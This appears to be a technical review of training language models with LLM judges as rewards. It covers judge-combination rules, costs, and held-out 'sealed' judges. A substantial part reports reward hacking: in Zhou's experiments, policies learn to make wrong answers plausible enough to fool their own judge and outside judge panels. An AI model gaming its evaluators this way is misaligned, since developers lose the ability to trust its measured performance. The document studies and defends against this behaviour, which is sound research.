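That gap equals the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, minus the share that were right but rejected. In one run, 80% of the answers were wrong. The trained judge accepted 90.6% of those and rejected about 3.5% of the right ones, so the gap was 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72. Nearly all of it came from wrong answers that the judge accepted.

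Zhou then had other judges score the same policy's answers. None of them had taken part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama, all agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The policy had learned to fool its own judge, and its wrong answers became more convincing to every other judge too. Requiring judges from three families to agree was barely better than using the Llama judge alone. The table shows the mildest of three runs, and on average the unanimous panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

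The panel accepted more wrong answers after training because each judge's false-positive rate had risen, not because the judges' errors had become more correlated. Before training, the three judges unanimously accepted 44% of wrong answers, compared with the 24% expected from independent judges with the same false-positive rates. After training, the figures were 55% and 47%, so the errors were closer to independent. A low correlation on a fixed set of answers offers little protection if the policy can find answers that raise every judge's false-positive rate at once.

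Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3 14B, a judge that Zhou had kept out of training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. It belongs to the same family as the policy and one member of the panel, so the result doesn't show how a judge from a fourth family would have fared.

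With training on the Llama judge alone, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy reached 0.40, compared with 0.61 for self-judging on the same 128 test problems. Zhou counts this as a failure, and the gap is still too large to be useful, but it is about a third smaller than with self-judging. Some of the difference may be because the Llama judge is stricter.

The problem also occurred with a policy outside the Qwen family, and without any training. When a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy judged itself, its pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and didn't rise in the other two. In a programming test, Zhou left the policy unchanged and picked the answer its judge rated highest. The gap grew from 0.20 with one answer to 0.59 with 16, while the share of programs that worked hardly changed.

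### Why no vote removes a fully shared error

If every judge accepts a wrong answer, any sensible voting rule accepts it too. Zhou extends this point to answers that each judge accepts only some of the time. The result covers all monotone voting rules, such as majority and unanimity, in which an extra vote to accept can never cause the panel to reject.

The argument assumes that each wrong answer has a plausibility *s*, that judge *i* accepts it with probability *q*ᵢ(*s*), which never falls as *s* rises, and that the judges decide independently given *s*. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accept is then the average of *q*₁(*s*)*q*₂(*s*)*q*₃(*s*), which is at least the product of the three separate averages. If the panel's rule is monotone, so that an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the chance that the panel accepts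 them.

Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are clumsy and half are plausible. Each of three judges accepts 20% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the plausible ones, so each has a false-positive rate of 55%. If their errors were fully independent, all three would accept about 17% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent only within each kind of answer, all three accept about 37%, because they are all more likely to accept the plausible ones. If the policy learns to make only plausible mistakes, all three accept 73% of its wrong answers, and a majority vote accepts 97%.

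The weakest assumption is that every judge responds to plausibility in the same direction. If one of the three accepts only 20% of the plausible answers, about 16% of them pass when all three must agree. Bold type could easily make some judges more accepting and others less. In Zhou's tests, though, all the judges became more accepting, which fits the assumption for this kind of error. Their verdicts on wrong answers were also positively correlated, at 0.29 to 0.38, but that is weaker support because differences in the problems could produce the same correlation.

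Zhou says a panel works best when its judges' mistakes are correlated only through plausibility, since any further positive correlation would make unanimity less effective. Zhou is right about positive correlation, but judges that compensate for each other's mistakes would do better than the formula allows. The theorem also doesn't show that a policy will reach the answers that every judge accepts, and the two Gemma runs without inflation suggest that it sometimes won't. The narrower practical lesson is that a panel needs at least one judge that rejects the plausible mistakes, and changing how the votes are counted can't supply one.

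### Answering before judging

Zhou's proposed remedy has the judge commit to its own answer before it votes. The procedure accepts the policy's answer only if the two match.

This puts a limit on the false-positive rate. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. So

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems.

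The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its limit was about 7%. When the prompt only told it to recompute the answer and reject anything uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted 3.5% under the same rule.

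Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchors the judge, so that it rates how plausible the answer looks instead of solving the problem. The results fit that explanation, but the comparison makes two changes at once. The judge answers first, and it can no longer give a high score to an answer that differs from its own. A test that required matching but let the judge answer in any order would show how much each change contributes.

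The remedy also prevented nearly all false positives when used as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-judging loop with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. With the Gemma policy and a Qwen judge, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%. Accuracy did not improve in either case.

This success is largely due to an unusual gap in ability. The policy had to answer without step-by-step reasoning and was right about 20% of the time, while the same model was right 93% of the time as a judge. In ordinary training, the judge may find the policy's hardest problems just as hard. If they also share a misconception, their wrong answers will match and the procedure will reward the error. A judge from another family could be useful in that case, because its wrong answer would match the policy's only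 if both models made the identical mistake.

The judge also has to be good enough to solve the task. In the programming test with 16 answers to choose from, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The models in these experiments were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from only 128 test problems. The strongest results also depend on answers that a program can match exactly, such as a number. Two good essays or medical explanations rarely match, and developers need a judge most for tasks like these. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or an executable test before it sees the answer, but leaves that to future work.

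## How several verdicts become one training signal

GRPO needs one score for each answer and DPO needs one winner for each pair, so a developer with several judges has to combine their verdicts into a single signal. The combination rule determines which judges' mistakes affect the policy. No rule can remove a mistake that every judge makes, but rules differ widely in how they treat an answer that only some judges like.

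### What each rule suppresses and discards

| Rule | Error it suppresses | Information it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | One judge's overrating or underrating, which it dilutes | Whether the judges agreed |
| Majority vote | One judge's error, however extreme | The strength of each preference, and the minority's verdict |
| Minimum score | Overrating, if at least one judge avoids it | Every score except the lowest |
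| Unanimous acceptance | Wrong answers that at least one judge rejects | Right answers that one judge wrongly rejects |
| Confidence weighting | Guesses by an unsure judge | Part of the unsure judge's verdict, even when it is right |
| Dropping contested answers | Rewards that depend on which judge is right | The contested answers, as training examples |

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares the mean with more cautious ways of combining scores. Under the mean, one judge that badly overrates an answer can still give that answer the highest combined score, so the policy can exploit that judge. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one judge does not overrate the answer, but it can be too conservative and hold back training. As a compromise, the developer can subtract from the mean an amount proportional to the variance of the judges' scores.

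The minimum and the unanimity rule also let the strictest judge decide the outcome. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts on 100 rubric criteria with human labels. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 25 criteria that people marked as unmet and rejected none that they marked as met. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 18. If a panel required both judges to accept, adding DeepSeek would change at most one of Claude's 100 verdicts. Unanimity also fails when every judge finds an answer plausible, as happened when Zhou used a three-family panel as the reward.

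There is little evidence that any of these rules is best. *Helping or Herding?* found that the minimum and a disagreement penalty did slightly better than the mean at smaller model sizes on a summarisation task. In the five-judge test by Afrin and Shihab, the minimum, a disagreement penalty and weights based on how the judges' errors correlate each led to a correct choice on 13 of 120 maths problems. The mean did so on 12, a difference too small to rank the rules.

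Averaging also gives more influence to a judge whose scores are widely spread. Suppose one judge gives two answers 9 and 5, while another gives them 7.0 and 7.4. The judges prefer different answers, but the first wins easily on average. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a judge on several rewards, standardises each reward within the group before adding them up. This method would produce a tie between the two answers above. Standardising gives the judges equal influence but, like GRPO, magnifies small differences.

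### One group of answers under three rules

Suppose two judges rate five answers to a medical question from 1 to 5. The last three columns show the standardised scores that GRPO would use under each rule. The dropping rule ignores any answer whose ratings differ by more than 1.2 points.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Mean | Minimum | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 4 | 4 | +1.18 | +1.75 | +1.58 |
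| B: correct but thin | 3 | 3 | −0.29 | +0.50 | 0 |
| C: polished, with a wrong dose | 5 | 2 | +0.44 | −0.75 | 0 |
| D: correct but unusual | 2 | 5 | +0.44 | −0.75 | 0 |
| E: poor | 2 | 2 | −1.77 | −0.75 | −1.58 |

The mean rewards the dangerous answer, C, and ranks it above B. The minimum penalises C, but penalises the good answer, D, just as much. Dropping excludes both C and D, and strengthens the push towards A because the remaining scores are less spread out.

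None of the three rules separates C from D. The two have the same pair of ratings with the judges swapped, so no rule that treats the judges alike could separate them from these ratings. The developer needs more evidence, such as which judge is more reliable or how sure each one was.

### Ties and the resolution of the reward

The minimum also gives C, D and E the same score, so the policy can't learn that D is better than E. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures this kind of loss with a tie rate, the share of answer pairs in a group with identical rewards. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are tied. The group still provides a signal, but only about the two weaker answers.

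The study trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions. Judges marked each rubric criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 scale lowered the tie rate in all eight settings. In seven, it also lowered the share of uniform groups, in which every answer has the same score. It led to a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Yet that judge was less accurate on the 0-to-10 scale in all four of its settings. A somewhat less accurate judge may therefore provide better training if it distinguishes more answers.

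The overall result is weaker than the one for GPT-OSS-20B, since chance alone would produce ten or more wins in 16 comparisons about 23% of the time. Having the judge mark all the criteria in one call instead of separately had the opposite effect on the reward, producing more uniform groups in all eight settings. It gave better policies in only six of 16 comparisons.

Other work also suggests that accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to a judge's value in training. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on scores from a Skywork reward model that was 86.4% accurate on RewardBench 2. That policy averaged 59.7% across twelve tests. Another policy averaged 69.3% after training with a Qwen judge that had only 1.7 billion parameters and applied rubrics that improved during training. The two setups differ in the form of the reward as well as the judge, so the comparison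 doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

The combining rule also affects how many distinct values the training signal can take. The mean of two five-point ratings can take nine values, the minimum can take five, and a majority vote on acceptance can take two. More values tend to produce fewer ties, but fewer ties are not always better, since random scores would almost never tie.

Asking the judge to compare answers is another way to break ties. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) has the judge compare every pair of attempts at a task instead of labelling each one "appropriate" or "inappropriate", which could give a whole group the same label. Each attempt is rewarded for its wins, with half a point for a tie. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons.

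### Confidence and disagreement in RaRE

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested two ways to improve on the mean, in a method they call RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 100 steps, sampling eight answers per prompt. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall rating.

Their confidence weights use the probabilities that a judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5 before it outputs one. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of rating *k*, the judge's expected rating, variance and weight are

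*E* = Σ *k* *p*(*k*), *V* = Σ (*k* − *E*)² *p*(*k*), *c* = 1 / (1 + *V*).

With *j* numbering the judges, the combined reward is

(1/5) × Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*E*ⱼ / Σⱼ *c*ⱼ.

Suppose Judge 1 gives ratings of 1 and 3 equal probability for answer D, while Judge 2 is certain of 5. Judge 1's expected rating is 2, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The weighted average is (0.5 × 2 + 5) / 1.5, or 4.0, while the unweighted average is 3.5. If both judges are certain about C, its score stays at 3.5, so the weights separate the two answers. But the weights help only when the mistaken judge is also the less certain one.

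The disagreement mask measures how far apart the ratings are, as a share of the scale:

*d* = (highest rating − lowest rating) / 4.

If *d* exceeds a threshold τ, the answer's reward becomes the average reward of the group's undisputed answers. Its standardised score is then zero, so it adds nothing to the update.

The table gives scores on the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench, with the same training rubrics throughout.

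| Source of the reward | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 | 0.246–0.267 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.286–0.307 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.299–0.320 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | 0.312–0.332 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 | 0.297–0.317 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with dropping | 0.347 | 0.337–0.357 |
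| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weights | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weights with dropping | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 |

When training used a single judge, the choice of judge made a difference of 4.3 points, and the best judge produced more than twice the improvement of the worst. Averaging Gemini with DeepSeek gave a worse result than using DeepSeek alone. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which those two judges disagreed most added 4.0 points. The best configuration beat the best single judge by 2.5 points and came first on all seven HealthBench themes.

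On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, RaRE averaged 0.412 over five training runs, against 0.406 for the best single judge. The difference is not statistically significant and amounts to less than one question on the 99-question test half. Liu and colleagues also tested one trained policy per method on all 198 questions, shuffling the answer options ten times. The RaRE policy scored 39.3% (95% interval 37.6 to 41.1). The policies trained with the best single judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS-120B, both scored 38.4% (37.3 to 39.5 and 37.0 to 39.8, respectively).

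### How much of the gain is reliable

GPT-4o mini was one of the training judges in the best configuration and also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may have learned its grader's preferences. When Liu and colleagues regraded the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, RaRE still came first, at 35.5% compared with 33.2% for DeepSeek alone. The policy trained on GPT-4o mini alone fell from 33.9% to 30.8%. The pair that used a plain mean with dropping had beaten DeepSeek alone by 0.9 points under the original grader but trailed it by 1.0 under the new one.

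Liu and colleagues credit dropping with most of the improvement, but its effect varied widely. It added 3.4 points to the confidence-weighted pair, but only 0.3 when GPT-4o mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only identified disputes. A plain mean of the two judges with dropping scored 0.295, more than 4 points below either judge alone.

The choice of threshold had equally erratic effects. On 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 without dropping any answers, 0.273 when it dropped 2% of them, 0.330 at 5%, 0.301 at 9% and 0.251 at 14%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would hurt and 5% would help, so chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation. Those differences may be as large as the effect of dropping answers.

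The HealthBench intervals reflect only the choice of test questions. They don't cover chance variation between training runs, because each configuration was trained only once. The full method's gain is promising, but the study doesn't establish how much each part contributes. Training also consisted of a single short run with unchanging judges, so the study doesn't show whether RaRE resists overfitting over several rounds or works when new judges replace the old ones. A developer who rotates judges would probably have to choose the threshold again for each new pair, which requires gold labels.

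### When the choice of judge mattered less

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang and colleagues also changed the training judge while keeping the questions and rubrics fixed. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and tested it on Arena-Hard and PLawBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal reasoning.

| Training judge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
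| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The results differ by less than 2 points on each test, and the smallest judge did best on two of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that applying the rubric reliably matters more than a judge's general ability.

*QUBRIC* and RaRE differ less when their results are measured against the improvement from training. Training with the worst judge in *QUBRIC* produced 55% to 74% of the best judge's gain, depending on the test, compared with 48% in RaRE. RaRE also compared five judges, while *QUBRIC* compared three, and comparing more judges tends to widen the range.

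Differences in grading may explain much of what remains. The *QUBRIC* judge gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, whereas a RaRE judge must weigh the criteria itself to reach one rating. The *QUBRIC* criteria also contain the facts the judge needs to check. For example, a criterion might require the answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, instead of asking for a scientifically accurate explanation. Judges agreed more on specific criteria than on vaguer ones, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 compared with 0.61, although the sample contained only 59 of the vaguer ones.

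The training data and policy also differed. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions and rubrics on which the initial policy passed 20% to 50% of the time, and their policy was larger and already fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Rubrics as Rewards*, the original paper on this kind of training, reported that structured rubrics make results depend less on the judge's size, which supports the explanation based on grading. But RaRE used that paper's rubrics and still found large differences. Having the five RaRE judges give a separate verdict on each criterion would test the explanation more directly.

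### What dropping does to hard and minority cases

Judges can disagree because a question is ambiguous, because one judge is more lenient, or because one noticed a mistake the other missed. Dropping the answers they disagree on treats all three cases alike. In four further runs, Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4o mini with a newer DeepSeek model and dropped about 25% of the answers. GPT-4o mini had given the more lenient rating to 99.6% of the dropped answers.

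One of the dropped answers concerned a child who refused to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that no one should override her refusal, but the answer argued that doing so could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. DeepSeek had applied the rubric correctly. Taking the minimum rating would have kept its low score, but because the answer was dropped, the policy got no penalty for the violation.

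Dropping can therefore prevent a trick that fools one judge from earning a reward, but it can't directly train the policy to stop using it. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping may also remove cases in which only one judge correctly flags a safety problem. In all seven configurations they broke down by category, training lowered the score on 132 prompts describing emergencies, by 1.1 points with DeepSeek alone and 3.4 with the best version of RaRE. Dropping can't be the main cause, since the single-judge policies declined too, but losing a correct warning in an emergency would be harmful.

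The mask may also shift training towards easier questions. Its best threshold in science removed about 24% of answers, roughly two from each group of eight. If the judges dispute most of the answers to a difficult question, the policy has little left to learn from, and a group with only one undisputed answer provides no signal. A developer can check for this by recording how often the mask removes answers of each type and difficulty.

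A constant difference in leniency can also trigger the mask unnecessarily. If one judge rates every answer a point higher than the other, *d* starts at 0.25, just below the medical threshold of 0.30. GRPO would have cancelled that difference anyway. Subtracting each judge's average rating before measuring disagreement would reserve the mask for answers that the judges rank differently.

Liu and colleagues tried to use the dropped answers by scoring them later according to how the policy's probabilities for them had changed. With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, this lowered the HealthBench score from 0.295 to between 0.248 and 0.284. Disputes may still contain useful information, because the policy's changing preferences are weak evidence about which judge was right, and a stronger judge or a person could supply better evidence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026)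 lists both review and abstaining as ways to handle uncertain judgments. A developer could also use different rules for different criteria, taking the minimum score on safety, where one correct objection should be enough, and the mean on matters such as clarity.

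## What the judges cost, and whether to train on them or check with them

A developer who spends more on judges' verdicts for training has less left for checking whether the training worked, so the price of a judge affects how best to use it.

### A worked budget

Yang and colleagues reported the prices of the two judges in their August 2026 study of rubric dropout. The cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, cost $0.15 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $0.60 per million output tokens. The strong judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $3 and $15 respectively.

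Suppose training runs for four rounds, each with 20,000 prompts and eight answers per prompt. That makes 640,000 judgments. If each one takes 1,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the run uses 960 million input tokens and 128 million output tokens. The bills are

cheap judge: 960 × $0.15 + 128 × $0.60 = $221

strong judge: 960 × $3 + 128 × $15 = $4,800.

| Arrangement | Judging bill | Calibration | Dependence on suppliers |
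|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap judge, frozen | $221 | Once | One provider throughout |
| Three cheap judges in rotation | About $221 | At every change | One provider at a time |
| Panel of three cheap judges | $662 | Once per judge | Three providers throughout |
| One strong judge, frozen | $4,800 | Once | One provider throughout |
| Judge retrained each round | GPU time and new labels | After every retraining | None, if the developer has the weights |
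| Strong judge, for checks only | $90 | Once | One provider, at checkpoints |

The last row assumes that the strong judge scores 300 answers at each of 40 checkpoints. Training with the cheap judge and checking with the strong one would cost $311 in total, less than half the price of the cheap panel.

These figures depend heavily on how many tokens the judge generates. If the strong judge reasons for 2,000 tokens before each verdict, its cost during training rises to $22,080.

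One compromise is to use the strong judge only for difficult cases. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sent about 6% to 18% of comparisons to a strong judge and left the rest to a reward model. In the budget above, using the cheap judge and having the strong judge also grade 10% of answers would cost $701 in total. But this method misses errors that the cheaper judge makes confidently, and it makes the strong judge part of the training.

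### Time and hardware

A hosted judge's rate limit can also slow training. In the same paper, the strong judge's provider allowed 200 requests a minute, and each batch produced 1,536 comparisons. Sending them all would have taken nearly eight minutes per batch, while sending only the selected ones took at most about a minute and a half. At 200 requests a minute, the 640,000 judgments in the budget would take 53 hours.

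Developers who run the judge themselves need more GPU time. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs with a judge and 8.8 hours on four without one, an increase of 33% in time and 66% in GPU-hours. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter judge added about 80 seconds to a 100-second training step, although it scored only one answer to each of 128 questions. A formal proof checker initially added about 200 seconds.

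Some of this waiting is avoidable. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, found that most of its overhead came from waiting for verdicts, and tested running the judge while the agents worked. Smaller judges also save time. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), training a model to verify claims took 120 hours on two GPUs with a 32-billion-parameter judge, but 48 hours on one GPU with eight purpose-built judges of 400 million parameters each. Average accuracy on the main tests fell only from 86.3 to 85.8.

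Training those small judges took another 24 GPU-hours. A developer could train a new set for each of four rounds and still use 144 GPU-hours instead of 240. A rotation also needs memory for only one judge at a time, whereas a self-hosted panel must either load all its judges at once or run them in turn.

### Calibration and reproducibility

Rotating judges adds little to the price of each judgment, but every change of judge requires new calibration. Refitting a judge's scale on 2,000 answers, as Wang did, would cost only about $15 with the strong judge at the budget's token counts. Collecting human labels to check that the new judge is accurate is the expensive part.

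*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested how many labels it takes to notice that a judge has changed. The method keeps a set of human-rated answers, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore them among its other work. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed, because the anchors and their ratings stay the same.

Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another, which shifted average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 new answers, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 simulated runs. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new answers, it detected the change in all 60. On a second dataset, of summaries, it detected the same change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set. Since the larger set was also checked four times as often, the results don't show how much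 the extra anchors alone helped.

Labelling 200 anchors would take a person about 17 hours at five minutes per answer. A developer can reuse the labels for the next judge in a rotation, but will need some new ones as the policy's answers change.

The two Gemini versions' average helpfulness scores differed by only 0.064, but they gave identical scores to just 64% of answers. Someone who repeated a training run with the newer version would therefore be using a noticeably different reward. Storing a copy of an open-weight judge avoids this problem. A panel of three hosted judges is more exposed to it, because a change in any member changes the combined reward.

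Repeating an ordinary significance test causes false alarms, because each test has a small chance of error and those chances add up. When Li ran such a test after every new anchor score, it gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's method, which is designed for continuous checking, gave one in 3% of the same runs.

### A judge cannot be both trainer and independent check

Under this budget, the strong judge can either supply the training reward for $4,800 or check the policy for $90. Using it for both defeats the purpose of the check, because a policy that has overfitted to the judge will also pass its check.

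*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about search systems, argues that once a system is trained on a judge's verdicts, that judge can no longer measure the system's improvement. For example, BM25, a standard method of ranking documents by keywords, gets a perfect score if researchers define the relevant documents as BM25's own top 20 results. Training on a judge's verdicts can still produce real improvements that people confirm, according to the essay.

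The essay also argues that panels and judges from other families offer no lasting protection, since developers can train on those too, and it recommends fresh human judgments in every evaluation cycle. The argument is stronger for public leaderboards, where many competing developers adopt the same judges, than for a single training run, where the developer can keep a judge out of training. Human labels don't stay independent either, because developers can train a reward model on them, so the protection comes from collecting new judgments on new answers.

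Some checks are more independent than others. *Rubric-Grounded RL* used its training judge to score held-out examples, which can show that the policy has not just memorised its training prompts, but not whether its gains are specific to that judge. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trained a Qwen policy with a larger Qwen judge, used Claude Opus 4.7 for the main evaluation, and had a DeepSeek model rescore some of the held-out answers. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise kept a panel of judges from three model families out of training.

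An independent check can also save money. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the strong judge's score peaked around step 240 of 600. If they had stopped there, they would have skipped 60% of the training and kept a better policy. A constant bias in the strong judge couldn't have caused the later decline, since it would have shifted every score by the same amount.

### Rescoring a gain with another family

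A developer who has already trained on judges from one model family can still use a judge from another to rescore the result. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, after improving an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They changed the agent's instructions, not its weights, but the risk is similar. OpenAI models ran the agent, rewrote its instructions and judged its citations, so the new instructions might simply have suited OpenAI's judges.

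On 12 held-out tasks, the OpenAI judges measured a gain of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.8 measured 0.129. The gain therefore didn't disappear when the judge changed, but 12 tasks are too few to establish that it was larger under Claude. In the main test, the changes on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 12 tasks has a standard error of about 0.09.

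Claude also agreed with a human annotator at least as often as the OpenAI judges did. On 45 citations, Claude agreed with the annotator about whether the source was relevant 91.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the OpenAI judges. Both agreed with the annotator 80.0% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. This is a useful spot check but not a full validation, because the only annotator was one of the paper's authors.

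### Who decides whether to keep a policy

Measuring a policy independently achieves little if the training judge still decides which policy continues. *Keep or Roll Back?*, from November 2026, tested this in robotics and driving. After each generation of training, a judge compared the new policy with the old one, and the loop kept the new one or rolled back. In some runs the loop's own judge decided, and in others a sealed judge did. The training process had no access to the sealed judge's data, settings or schedule.

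| Test | Judge inside the loop | Sealed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot arm | A classifier that recognises success from camera images | The simulator's own record of success, from new starting conditions |
| Simulated driving | A model that predicts a driving score | The actual driving score in Boston, a city absent from training |
| Real electric van | The simulator's driving score | Distance driven before a person intervened |

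The sealed judge ran the new policy and the previous one under the same conditions, one pair of runs at a time, and recorded the difference in their scores. After each pair, a statistical test updated a range for the average difference. The loop kept the new policy if the whole range rose above zero, and rolled back if the whole range fell below zero or the evaluation budget ran out first.

The table counts decisions in the first five generations of the simulated runs. A "worse" policy is one that the sealed judge scored lower than its predecessor, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes by the sealed judge.

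| Test and deciding judge | New policies | Kept | Worse policies kept | Confirmed gains rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, sealed judge | 45 | 12 | – | – |
| Robot arm, classifier | 45 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Driving, sealed judge | 15 | 0 | – | – |
| Driving, loop's own judge | 30 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In driving, every policy that the loop's own judge kept was worse. The study separates two reasons why a reported gain may be false:

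reported gain − sealed gain = (reported gain − true gain on the loop's data) + (true gain on the loop's data − sealed gain).

The first bracket is the judge's error, and the second is the part of a real improvement that doesn't carry over to new conditions. In three further driving runs, policies improved by about 0.05 on the loop's own evaluation data but lost 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. Even a judge that made no errors on the loop's data would have kept 8 of the 15 policies in those runs, so using a different judge is not enough if it is given the same prompts.

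The sealed judge also let real improvements through. In a driving loop designed to produce them, it accepted all 11 policies that were a first step up from the starting policy, while the loop's own judge accepted one. The final driving score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the sealed judge and to 0.649 with the loop's own. Using true scores on the loop's own data gave a higher score still, 0.689, because gains on that data carried over and the sealed judge's test was too strict to confirm the smaller ones.

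The benefit was less clear with the robot arm. When the researchers tested the policies on familiar starting positions, final success rates rose by an average of 18 points under the sealed judge and 21 under the classifier. On new positions, the gains were 6 points under the sealed judge and 2 under the classifier.

The van test compared two published versions of a driving policy, one of which had received extra training on the simulator's score. It did not run a whole training loop. The version with extra training drove further into a curve in all six blind comparisons, by 10.4 metres on average, though neither version completed the route.

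### Why freezing the classifier changed so little

The robot-arm classifier was a co-evolving judge, retrained on its own labels in every generation. To see whether this retraining had caused its mistakes, the researchers replayed all 114 decisions, including those from longer runs, with a copy frozen before the loop began, and only seven decisions differed.

The main reason is that retraining barely changed the classifier's choice of training data. In 98 of the 114 generations, the two versions disagreed about at most one of the 300 attempts the loop had collected. But retraining occasionally caused serious damage. After a generation with no failed attempts to learn from, the classifier could lose its ability to recognise failure, and in two of the seven cases it accepted every failed attempt by the next policy.

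None of the seven differences changed which policy a run kept. Three occurred in runs where the sealed judge made the decision. In the other four, the frozen classifier would have rejected the new policy, while the retrained one gave an inconclusive result, but either result led to a rollback.

In one generation, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures, including some in which the arm was still holding the object at the edge of the basket. The frozen copy scored two failures of this kind at 0.95 and 0.96 out of 1, so the error was present from the start and freezing would not have prevented it.

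Off-the-shelf judges weren't a reliable substitute. The researchers tried five on those 196 failures, and three accepted more of them than the classifier did. This is a problem for applying the results to language models, because the sealed judges in the simulations had access to the true outcome, which a judge of essays or medical advice doesn't have. When the researchers tried a vision-language model in place of the sealed judge, it accepted 24% of failures and rejected 18% of successes.

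### Rules for a held-out judge

A held-out judge should come from a different family than the policy, the training judge and any model whose answers the policy learned from. Otherwise it may share the weaknesses that training has taught the policy to exploit. A judge from a different family can still share those weaknesses, as Zhou's experiments showed.

The prompts used for checking should stay hidden from whatever produces the next policy, including people who adjust the training settings. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, the training processes could not open the sealed judge's files. The prompts should also be new, but they need not come from a very different setting. In the driving loop, about 70% of the drop from its own data to Boston already appeared on new recordings from the training cities.

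The developer should decide in advance what result will trigger a rollback. Suppose the held-out judge compares the old and new policies' answers to 300 sealed prompts, in random order, and the developer keeps the new policy only if it wins at least 165 times. If the two policies are equally good, the new one has just under a 5% chance of passing. If that is true in each of four rounds, the chance of keeping at least one policy that is no better is about 17.5%. The rule would also reject a better policy, one that wins 55% of comparisons on average, almost half the time.

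The developer also needs to set the number of prompts in advance, unless the test allows for checking results repeatedly as they come in. When the driving researchers applied an ordinary test after every ten recordings, it accepted 5.9% of the comparisons that had no real gain, instead of the intended 2.5%. Their own test accepted none of these, but it used more than twice as much data as a single test on 50 recordings, which found nearly as many of the real gains.

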